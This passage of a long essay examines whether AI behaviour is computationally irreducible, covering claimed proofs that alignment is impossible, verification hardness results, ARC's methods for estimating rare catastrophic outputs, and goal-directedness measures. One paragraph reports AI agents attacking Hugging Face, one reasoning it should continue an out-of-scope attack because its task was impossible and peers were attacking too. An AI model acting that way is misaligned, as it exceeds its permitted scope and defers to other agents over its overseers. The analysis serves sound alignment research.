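Park draws on McElreath and Boyd's textbook *Mathematical Models of Social Evolution*, which he quotes in *The limited upside of interpretability*, for his view that coarse-grained models mostly predict the direction of a change. These predictions are called comparative statics. Predicting the size of the effect in the voter turnout example would first require measuring "crisis" on a numerical scale. McElreath and Boyd add that even simple models can show whether a relationship is, for example, linear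 or exponential.

Fisher's principle, Park's example of a rare precise prediction, works because departures from an equal sex ratio correct themselves. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female. Parents with an inherited tendency to produce sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The reasoning works for many species because it doesn't depend on which genes are involved or how the animals live.

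Park's examples come mainly from biology and the social sciences, and other sciences do better at prediction, as the commenter who contrasted ecology with chemistry pointed out. Modellers of large biological molecules have used coarse-graining since Levitt and Warshel's work in 1975, and *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (2021) counts these models among the method's successes. Pennekamp and colleagues (2017, *Ecological Complexity*) report that some ecologists consider medium- and long-term prediction impossible in their field, while others have shown that models based on known mechanisms can be precise and reliable. We can therefore infer little from irreducibility about how precise a coarse-grained model will be.

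### The AlphaZero argument

A commenter named Erik replied to Park with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Someone who roughly knows how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Erik then imagined a chess-playing neural network that had never been run. If researchers examined its internals and found that it searched through possible moves and gave high values to winning positions, they could make an educated guess that it was good at chess. He thought that important facts about an advanced AI, such as whether it would kill everyone, might also be easy to find, and that Park's argument did not rule this out.

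The example shows that an outcome can be more predictable than the steps leading to it. If the opponent defends differently, AlphaZero changes its moves and still wins. But the prediction depends partly on facts outside the program, such as the opponent's strength, and would fail against an equally good player. It also concerns chess, which has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning. Another commenter objected that Erik had chosen cases in which the danger could be read from the AI's internals, while harm might also come from its interactions with the wider world. Park accepted that internals could yield important coarse-grained predictions, but said that researchers would have to be extremely lucky to find them quickly. His objection is about the speed of research and would also apply to a reducible network.

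A coarse model can answer a question about an irreducible system with little computation only if the details it leaves out rarely change the answer. In rule 146 they never do. In a gas their effects cancel out, and natural selection corrects their effects on the sex ratio. The model must also be much easier to run than the system, which rules out the 63-symbol version of rule 110, and its starting information must be available without running the system first. The system determines which questions meet these conditions. Predicting whether an AI will deceive its users could take little computation if deception depends on a stable goal that researchers can identify, but it would take much more if deception depends on small differences in the wording of a request.

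## Whether neural networks and AI agents are irreducible

"AI system" may mean a neural network that turns one input into one output, a language model that generates a long text using its own earlier output as input, or an agent that acts on the world and responds to what happens next. A shortcut is much more likely to exist for some of these than for others, so it makes little sense to ask whether AI in general is irreducible.

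### A single pass, a chain of thought and an agent at work

In a single pass, an input goes through each of the network's layers once, so a network with 100 layers performs 100 rounds of arithmetic, however hard the question is. A round may involve billions of multiplications, but they run in parallel. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, note that such a pass always finishes, because the number of layers is finite and each layer does a fixed amount of work.

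Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer combines information from many positions in a text at once. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Multiplying two long numbers is one of them. Most complexity theorists believe the class excludes problems that seem to need many steps in a row, such as working out the order of five cards after a long series of shuffles.

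A single pass therefore cannot contain a long irreducible process. If the number of successive steps needed to find the nth row of rule 30 grows with n, a transformer with 100 layers cannot find that row in one pass once n is large enough. Anyone who has the weights can get the network's answer to a particular input by running it, usually in a fraction of a second, so a shortcut would save little time. A shortcut would be much more useful for questions about many inputs, such as how often the network gives a dangerous answer.

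A language model can do longer computations by writing out its intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each pass through the model produces one token (a word or part of a word), which becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a longer text allows more successive steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that if the number of written steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. Such a model could run rule 110 by writing down one row after another.

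The time hierarchy theorem then implies that for some of these models, no method finds the answer with much less computation than the model itself uses. But a particular model may still be easy to predict on a particular question. If a model writes 5,000 words before concluding that 17 × 24 is 408, someone with a pocket calculator could have predicted that answer with far less computation.

In a 2023 essay, *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, Wolfram suggested that the more fully a system uses its computational power, the more irreducible its behaviour is and the harder it is to train. This is a conjecture based on his experience with simple programs. If he is right, the networks that learn best from examples should be less irreducible than randomly chosen programs of the same size, and results about arbitrary programs would be a poor guide to them.

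Developers can copy a neural network exactly and run the copy as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but a program can save the random numbers and reuse them. Running a copy first skips none of the computation, but it may be as good as a shortcut for someone who only wants to know the outcome in advance. An agent is harder to predict this way because its behaviour also depends on its environment. If a company plans to use a coding agent on its software on Monday, its staff can run a copy on the same files on Sunday and see what it does. But they cannot copy the customer messages that will arrive on Monday, the web pages the agent will open or the replies of colleagues who work with it.

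This supports Park's point that predicting an agent in detail requires the exact environment, but it weakens the role of irreducibility in his argument, because the same would be true of an agent whose network had an excellent shortcut. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a case where the environment included other agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. Testing that agent alone would have left out its peers' attacks, which were one of the reasons it gave.

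### A claimed proof that misalignment is inevitable

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, make a much stronger claim in the journal *PNAS Nexus*. They say that they have proved mathematically that sufficiently general AI systems cannot be fully aligned. They set out the early steps in a 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, and the formal part in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*. The argument runs as follows:

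1. A system with general intelligence must be universal. Systems limited to something like Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition but not multiplication, are predictable but cannot express enough.
2. By Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a universal system working within a formal framework will meet statements that are true but that the framework cannot prove. It must then rely on heuristics or outside data, which may have unpredictable results.
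3. Any constraints on the system form a larger framework, which is incomplete too. No finite stack of controls can therefore guarantee predictability.
4. No procedure can decide whether an AI agent's outputs will eventually settle down, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem.
5. AI behaviour is therefore unpredictable, irreducible and uncontrollable, and full alignment is impossible.

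Universality does not by itself make a system hard to predict. A laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, yet it is easy to predict when it runs a calculator program. Rule 110, which is also universal, is easy to predict when it starts from an all-white row. So even if general intelligence requires universality, a generally intelligent system may spend most of its time on predictable tasks. Presburger arithmetic is also an odd example of predictability. A procedure exists that settles every statement in it, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such procedure takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst cases. The argument conflates whether a question is decidable with whether its answer is quick to compute.

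The argument from Gödel's theorems has a similar gap. The theorems limit what a formal framework can prove, but a system that can't prove a statement need not behave erratically. A program that searches for a proof for ten seconds and then prints "don't know" behaves predictably even when the statement is unprovable. Some constraints also work without settling such statements. For example, a device that stops a robot arm from moving faster than a metre per second works regardless of what the robot's software can prove.

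The fourth step contains the only worked proof, which relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues take any program M with an input x and imagine an agent that simulates M(x) internally. If the simulation stops, the agent's outputs become constant. If it never stops, the outputs keep changing forever. A procedure that could determine whether this agent's outputs settle would also determine whether M stops on x, so no such procedure can work for every agent.

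That is correct, but they also conclude that the question is undecidable for "any LLM AI agent" (LLM stands for large language model), which doesn't follow. A question is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every case in a class, but it may still be answerable for particular cases. For example, an agent that always answers "hello" belongs to the class, and we know that its outputs have already settled. Melo and colleagues prove a similar theorem and stress that it concerns *arbitrary* AI systems.

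The theorem also concerns the wrong property, because an agent's outputs can settle into something harmful, and a harmless agent that writes a new poem each morning never settles. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns "aligned" or "not aligned". Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, then implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether the judge would return "aligned" for all its outputs.

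Real computers are finite, so the halting problem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with a fixed amount of memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Melo and colleagues reply that this helps little in practice. One megabit of memory already has about 2^1,000,000 possible states, and checking a computer by going through its states would take a much bigger computer, whose own behaviour someone would then have to check. This is a good argument against trying to verify every system by brute force, but it does not apply to a system simple or orderly enough to check in some other way. In the experiments that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues report alongside the proof, every debate between language models was certain to stop, because it ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes.

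The last step fails even if we grant all the others, because whether a system is predictable doesn't determine whether it is aligned. AlphaZero's moves are unpredictable, but it does what its users want. A program that deletes every file it can reach is predictable but misaligned. A system can also be aligned even if no one has proved that it is. An announcement by King's College London, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, describes the result as ruling out "perfect guaranteed alignment". That claim is easier to defend because it leaves open that developers might build an aligned system without being able to guarantee it.

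The experiments count against the claim that AI behaviour is uncontrollable. In ten ethical debates totalling 1,029 comments, a human provocateur challenged proprietary models and two contrarian models challenged open ones. The proprietary models mostly kept to their positions and a positive tone, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute to their guardrails. The open models changed their positions more often, chiefly under the influence of the contrarians. An intentional model uses patterns like these, and both patterns depend on steering by developers or other agents. Yet Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues use the same proof to conclude in their supplement that steering AI behaviour is impossible.

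In practice, they propose a population of AI agents with different goals, which they call "agentic neurodivergence". They argue that if the agents' objectives are unrelated, the probability that all of them behave harmfully falls exponentially as their number grows. With ten independent agents that each have a 10% chance of becoming harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. But the chance that at least one does is about 65%, and one may be enough to cause the harm. It is also doubtful that models trained on much the same text would behave independently.

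### How hard it is to verify alignment

Großmann's survey of verification results is a better guide to what mathematics rules out. The results below come from Katz and colleagues (2017), Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), Agarwal (2026) and Alfonseca and colleagues (2021). A feed-forward network passes its input through its layers once. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the rule that a unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

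| What someone wants to check | Difficulty in the worst case | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| A simple property of a ReLU network | NP-complete | Katz and colleagues |
| A non-trivial alignment property of a feed-forward network, over all its inputs | NP-hard | Agarwal |
| A simple property of one idealised kind of transformer | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| A non-trivial alignment property of a system with a universal architecture | Undecidable | Agarwal |
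| Whether an action of a sufficiently expressive system will cause harm | Undecidable | Alfonseca and colleagues |

Every known method for solving NP-complete or NP-hard problems has a running time that grows explosively in the worst cases. EXPSPACE-complete problems require memory that grows exponentially in the worst cases.

A feed-forward network is quick to run but hard to verify because it has so many possible inputs. A network that takes 1,000 yes-or-no values has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and an alignment property that must hold for all of them could fail on just one. This obstacle is different from irreducibility, because even if there were a shortcut for computing the output for each input, checking every input could still be infeasible.

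Großmann says that these are worst-case results and do not show that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. He claims that general guarantees are infeasible for systems that will operate in open-ended conditions. The heading of that part of his paper, "Alignment is not solvable", is a stronger claim. A network built to defeat a verifier may be extremely hard to check, while one produced by ordinary training might not be. How hard trained networks are to check is still an empirical question that worst-case theorems don't answer.

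According to Großmann, Agarwal also shows that no finite set of observations can generally certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. Two systems can behave identically in every test so far and differ in the next one. Similarly, the philosopher Marcus Arvan claims in Scientific American to have proved that whatever goals developers give a language model, they can never know whether it has learned a misaligned interpretation of those goals until it misbehaves, and that safety testing can at best create the illusion that the problem is solved.

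Arvan's conclusion does not depend on irreducibility, and Beth's objection to Park can also be raised against it. No finite record of a friend's behaviour rules out a betrayal next year, yet we would say that people sometimes know whether a friend is trustworthy. If knowledge requires certainty about every possible situation, we lack it about people too. If good evidence is enough, a finite record can supply some, and how much depends on what else we know about the system.

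Melo and colleagues accept that verifying arbitrary systems is impossible and propose building systems that are easy to verify. To show the impossibility, they imagine a verifier that always decides correctly whether a program is aligned, then construct a program that runs a copy of the verifier on itself and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. Their proposal could work because this contradiction requires a program that can run the verifier, and developers can avoid it by choosing only from programs with a known, restricted structure.

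Their method starts with a finite set of components that have been proved to be aligned, and ways of combining them that preserve alignment. The infinitely many systems that can be built this way are therefore also aligned. They also describe a filter that works for any model guaranteed to halt. It passes each output to the judge and replaces rejected outputs with a harmless default.

Loops complicate this. A language model stops writing when it produces a special end token, but nothing guarantees that it will, so developers set a maximum length. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop may never end even though each call does. The judge evaluates single outputs, not the agent's whole course of action. Melo and colleagues therefore want every autonomous system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps, enforced, for example, by a counter. They concede that this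 limit makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned, and that checking alignment may still be intractable.

They assume that someone has already written a function that correctly recognises an aligned output, and say that writing it is the main difficulty in practice. To judge whether an email will do harm, the function would need to predict how the recipient, who is part of the system's environment, will respond. Großmann adds that combining aligned systems does not always produce an aligned whole, because the systems can interact badly. For example, an answer that names a chemical and another that gives a quantity may each be harmless, but together amount to instructions for a poison. Building a system from verified parts works only for properties that are preserved when the parts are combined, such as always finishing within a time limit, and harmlessness may not be one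 of them.

### Looking for shortcuts: the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation founded by Paul Christiano, has tried to find out directly whether networks allow shortcuts. It studies how to estimate a network's average output over a given distribution of inputs. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of a catastrophe. The usual method, sampling, is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. ARC wants to estimate the average from the network's weights, with less computation or a smaller error than sampling.

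ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowing a network's structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of the catastrophe by sampling it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the results.

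ARC conjectures that a method based on structure can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator, which is a program that receives the network's weights, an explanation of their structure and a tolerance ε. For every setting of the weights there should be some explanation, roughly no longer than the weights themselves, that lets the estimator meet three conditions:

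- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is no larger than we would expect from averaging 1/ε² random runs.
- It is "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure and does not generalise from trials.

As stated, the principle is trivial, because the explanation could just contain the average. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context, which the explanation cannot depend on. The estimator must do well on average over random contexts, so it has to work for many different questions about the network.

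ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose an estimator has no useful information about a network's structure except that its average output should be 0, and the network then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs checked. A sampler would estimate that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimator would adjust only for those 100 of the 2ⁿ inputs, keeping its estimate near 0 until it is given a reason why the other outputs should be similar.

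The intuition behind the principle is that a large departure from the expected average must have a cause, which we can identify in an explanation. For example, a circuit might output 1 when (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) are both true, with each input independently true half the time. If we treat the two brackets as independent, we estimate the chance of a 1 as ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both brackets use x₂. By including the shared input in the explanation, we can correct the estimate without running the circuit.

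Some behaviour has no such explanation. In another of ARC's examples, a circuit has 100 inputs, but its output depends only on the first ten, and in an arbitrary way. An explanation can reduce the problem to 1,024 cases, but an estimator must still check each one. If it has time for only 512, it will do only slightly better than sampling. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general, though it expects to beat sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure.

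The principle is therefore compatible with irreducibility, since it concerns averages and allows the estimator as much time as sampling would take. It is still a bold conjecture, because one special case covers every Turing machine stopped after a million steps. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that a broad version would allow us to estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. That goes well beyond Erik's prediction that AlphaZero will win, because it would give a win rate and would apply to evenly matched players too. They also suggest testing the conjecture on the average behaviour of cellular automata.

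The explanations that ARC has in mind need not make sense to people. They could be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as a program can use them. Someone would also have to find them, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which a program constructs the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training itself. Nobody has proved either version.

### How the 2026 method works

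Wu and colleagues at ARC have established something like the principle for one kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP is a feed-forward network in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function such as ReLU. Every layer in their networks has the same number of units, n, called the width. The weights are random, as they are before training, and the inputs come from a normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights.

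We can calculate the exact average output of a network with a single hidden layer by hand. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and weights 3 and 4. Its weighted sum follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. ReLU replaces the negative half of the curve with zeros, which leaves a mean of 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. Multiplying each unit's mean by its output weight and adding the results gives the network's average. This takes about as much computation as running the network once, while an estimate from sampling would still have some error after a million runs.

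Deeper networks are harder, because the values that reach the second hidden layer no longer follow an exact bell curve and are correlated with one another. The method describes them by their cumulants, a series of statistics in which the first order consists of the means and the second of the variances and covariances. All higher orders are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from one. The method then goes through the network in this way:

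1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Every variance is 1 and everything else is 0.
2. At each weighted sum, compute the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights. This step adds no error of its own.
3. At each activation function, approximate the function by a series of polynomials, keep a limited number of terms, and use them to estimate the cumulants of the result.
4. Repeat for every layer, keeping cumulants only up to a chosen order K.
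5. Report the estimated means of the final layer.

This procedure never runs the network on an input. Keeping more orders of cumulants makes the estimate more accurate for wide networks but takes more computation. Wu and colleagues had to treat separately the cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once, because these do not shrink as the network gets wider. Without this correction and one other, the error stayed the same at every width, but with both it fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

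They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small errors, the best version reaches a given accuracy in time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The saving is a factor of about n, the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they believe it can be extended to others. In tests with ReLU networks of width 256, the advantage shrank sharply with depth. For the same amount of arithmetic, the improved versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. The reference answers came from about 17 billion samples per network.

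The result shows that a network's internals can provide a shortcut, at least to its average output. This weakens Park's wider case, because the researchers did not need to guess what the network was trying to do or understand its parts. It does not contradict his third premise, which concerns the detailed behaviour of an agent in a particular environment. The method gives an average over mathematically specified inputs and does not help predict the output for any one input.

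A more serious limit is that the method relies on random weights, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and a method that drops them will then give inaccurate estimates. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because their guarantees do not cover partly trained networks. The method is also often slower than sampling on actual hardware despite doing less arithmetic, since they made no serious attempt to optimise it.

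ARC also does not yet know how to estimate the average output of random recurrent networks, which are universal and apply the same weights repeatedly. Reusing the weights can build up structure that would be very unlikely in an MLP. ARC thinks that a solution might be a large step towards the general principle. Irreducibility is most plausible in systems that reuse weights in this way, including language models writing a chain of thought, but the existing results cover only networks without such loops, where it was least likely.

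### Rare outputs

The most important behaviour can be too rare to show up in an average. If a network does something catastrophic once in ten million runs, 10,000 test runs will almost certainly not show it. The cumulant method has its largest advantage over sampling for such rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, so that the average output was the probability of a rare event. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the method's typical error was under 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples take. Sampling with the same amount of arithmetic does worse than simply estimating the probability as zero.

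In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, ARC had earlier tried to estimate how often a trained language model would choose a particular next token when the input was a random string from a specified source, such as Python code or English words. The models were very small, with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of the events even once.

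The most accurate methods used importance sampling. They look for inputs that make the target token more likely, run the model on many of them, and correct for their rarity. ARC's other approach fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values and extends it into the range where no samples fall. The better version splits each set of values into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so a thousand real samples yield a million artificial ones. This version was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than fitting a bell curve, which was barely better than always giving the same answer.

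Importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the rare event, a weakness that the experiments did not expose. ARC gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is infeasible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate at about one in 2²⁵⁶, because the function's outputs behave as if they were random. If a dangerous output depended on an input this hard to find, searching for examples would fail, but an estimate based on the network's structure might still succeed.

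These experiments are far from estimating the probability that an AI agent will deceive someone. They covered only single output tokens, and the tokens of the random input were independent of each other. ARC notes that the behaviour people worry about involves long texts or actions in the outside world. Even among the small models tested, the best method depended on the model's size. A method that scored each input token separately did best on the smaller ones, but a method that considered the whole input at once did better on the larger ones, which ARC attributes to more complicated interactions between tokens.

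## How a model of goals, knowledge and habits predicts behaviour

Unlike ARC's estimators, an intentional model predicts an agent's behaviour without using information about its internal mechanism. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of why this works, and machine-learning researchers have since formalised parts of it mathematically.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting a system, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes the system will work as its designers intended, as most people do when they set an alarm clock. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves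 those wants.

The observer can start by assuming that the agent believes the truths that matter to it and that it has had the chance to learn. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an online summary of Dennett's view, gives the example of people discussing AI in a pub while a football match is on television. Those who care about AI but not football will probably remember the conversation and not the score.

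Predicting behaviour from a person's goals, knowledge and habits takes far less work than predicting it from physics. Anyone can predict that a person will duck if a brick flies at her head. To predict this from physics, an observer would have to trace the light from the brick to her eye and the signals from her eye to her muscles. Dennett (1991) says in *Real Patterns* that this will always be intractable.

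*Real Patterns* is about whether beliefs and desires are real or only a convenient fiction. Dennett begins with a picture made of 900 black or white dots that form five black bars. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots don't fit the bars, a sender can use far fewer bits by describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions at about ten bits each. If half the dots don't fit, describing the bars saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

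A pattern is often useful without the list of exceptions. With a quarter of the dots wrong, the shortest exact description takes about 730 bits, but "five bars with 25% noise" takes one line, and someone who uses it to bet on each dot will win three times in four. Dennett imagines two such gamblers. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones dismisses as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time but has to work much harder for each prediction. Both patterns are real, because both gamblers get rich by using them. Which one is better to use depends on how much errors matter and how much work the calculation takes.

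Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, an automaton in which a cell with exactly three live neighbours is live at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is dead. Predicting by applying this rule to every cell is the physical stance, and it never fails. Some groups of cells behave like objects. A "glider" of five cells moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy it in four steps. Predicting in terms of gliders and eaters is the design stance, which is faster but goes wrong if stray live cells get in the way.

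Engineers could in principle build a computer from such parts and have it play chess. A self-reproducing machine that contains such a computer would take up about 10¹³ cells, by one estimate. An observer who knew how the cells encode chess moves could take the intentional stance and ask what White's best move is, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

This comparison makes the intentional stance look more powerful than it is. Someone with a copy of the chess program could run it on a laptop and get the exact move, also without following any cells. An observer using the intentional stance doesn't need the program, but gets a less precise prediction. Dennett says that in chess the observer can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves, which would leave three out of thirty. The observer also has to discover the encoding first, which Dennett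 compares to breaking a cipher.

### Noisy rational action

Real agents make mistakes, so a formal model has to say how often. The standard formula gives the probability of an action as

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)),

where V(a) is the value of action a for the agent's goal and the sum runs over every action b that is open to the agent. The number β is the rationality parameter. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. As β grows, the agent takes the best action more and more reliably. Each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of an action by e^β.

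MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, justify this formula on the grounds that it makes the fewest assumptions. A policy is the rule, explicit or not, by which an agent selects its action in a given situation. The formula picks the most random policy that achieves a given average value, so it assumes nothing about the agent except its goal and how well the agent achieves it.

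Suppose an office corridor has a coffee machine at the right end and a printer at the left. A woman is walking along it, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want either one. A step towards her goal is worth 2 units more than a step away, and β is 1, so she steps towards her goal with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%.

A step to the right is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if she wants coffee as if she wants the printer. After one such step the odds are 7.4 to 1 for coffee, and after three they are 7.4³, or about 400 to 1. To predict her next step, the observer averages over both goals, which gives a 79% chance of a step to the right after one step and 88% after three. Even an observer who was certain she wanted coffee could not put the chance above 88%, because about one step in eight goes the wrong way.

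Her destination is much easier to predict. If she starts five steps from each end and keeps walking until she reaches one, she has a 99.995% chance in the model of reaching the end she wants. A wrong step delays her, but she then heads back towards her goal.

Suppose someone swaps the two machines overnight. The formula must use the values she expects, so if she wants coffee and has not heard about the swap, she still steps right 88% of the time. An observer who forgets that she doesn't know will predict the opposite. If she has heard a rumour and is 75% sure the coffee is still on the right, a step to the right is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 unit more to her than a step to the left, and she takes it 73% of the time.

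A habit can produce the same probability. A simple model gives the habitual action a bonus in familiar circumstances, whatever the agent's goal. Suppose she knows about the swap, but years of turning right have given that direction a bonus of 3 units. Left is worth 2 units more for getting coffee, so right leads by 1 unit and she again steps right 73% of the time.

The observer therefore can't tell from her first step whether she is misinformed or acting out of habit, but can tell from how she responds when her situation changes. If a colleague tells her where the coffee is, the misinformed walker's chance of stepping to the right falls to 12%, while the habitual walker's stays at 73%. If the habitual walker comes in by an unfamiliar door and loses her usual cue, she steps towards the coffee 88% of the time.

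### What survives a change of environment

Tendencies are leanings that show up across many goals and situations, such as haste, caution or politeness. In the formula, a careless person might have a low β, and a polite one might have a small bonus for every action that lets someone else go first. Each kind of fact about an agent supports a different sort of prediction:

| | What it predicts | After the environment changes |
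|---|---|---|
| Goals | The same result by a new route | Still useful if the agent still has the goal and can find a way to reach it |
| Knowledge | Which route the agent takes and which mistakes it makes | Still useful where the world is as the agent believes; elsewhere it predicts errors until the agent learns |
| Habits | The same action when familiar circumstances recur | Useless once the cue is gone |
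| Tendencies | How often or in what manner the agent does something, over many occasions | Partly useful, more for averages than for single actions |

Goals carry over best to new situations, but only together with knowledge. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds this into its definition of an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies. In its example, an agent that answers questions about the weather from a station's readings learns that the wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind". If the agent is "robustly capable", which the paper defines as adopting the best policy after every change, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other instruments or from how windy the place usually is. A system with only the habit of repeating the gauge would go on reporting no wind.

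If we know either an agent's goal or its beliefs, we can often infer the other from its actions. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants food, so where it looks shows where it believes the food is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

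### Agents and devices

The odds of 400 to 1 in the corridor compare only two goals, so they are not evidence against a third possibility, that the walker is a machine that always steps right. Such a machine would certainly take three steps to the right, while someone who wants coffee would do so with probability 0.88³, or 68%. The three steps therefore slightly favour the machine.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a general test for such cases. They define a device as a system described directly by a rule from its inputs and past actions to its next action. They define an agent as a system described by a goal, which takes the best action for that goal except for some proportion of errors. Any system can be described in either way. The test asks which description predicts the observed behaviour better:

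P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents considered, and M_device is the same average over the devices. The formula assumes that agents and devices were equally likely at the start. Simpler rules and goals can receive more weight in the averages.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wanted to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was directly in front of them. Such a device is a table that maps contexts to actions, which is close to a model of pure habit.

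When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. The odds also favoured a device when the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, though an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 900 to 1 that it was an agent. The odds for an agent were about 100,000 to 1 when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because no simple reaction explains how it got through the walls at all.

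The results depend heavily on which descriptions the observer allows. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course and went to the green one. The test classified it as an agent if the model let agents change their goals, and as a device if it didn't. The test gave a 92% probability that a triangle moving at random for 100 steps was a device, but guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have predicted its path better than either description. The test therefore shows only which of two descriptions is better, and both may be poor.

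### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how far a system's behaviour fits a given goal, rather than asking whether it is an agent. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a single decision with n options, the MEG of a policy π with respect to a goal U is

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(a) − log(1/n)],

where P_β is the noisy-rational formula for that goal and E is the average over what the policy really does. In words, the measure finds the β that makes the formula predict the behaviour best, and reports how much better this prediction is than a random guess.

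In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. Reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, the same gap of 2 units as in the corridor. For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = 0.69 and the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that moves at random has a MEG of 0. The walker in the corridor, who is right 88% of the time, has a MEG of 0.33.

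Multiplying all the values by ten does not change MEG, which is always 0 for a goal the system cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum score, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is. In a test on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues made a goal easier to reach, and MEG for that goal fell. When many policies reach a goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

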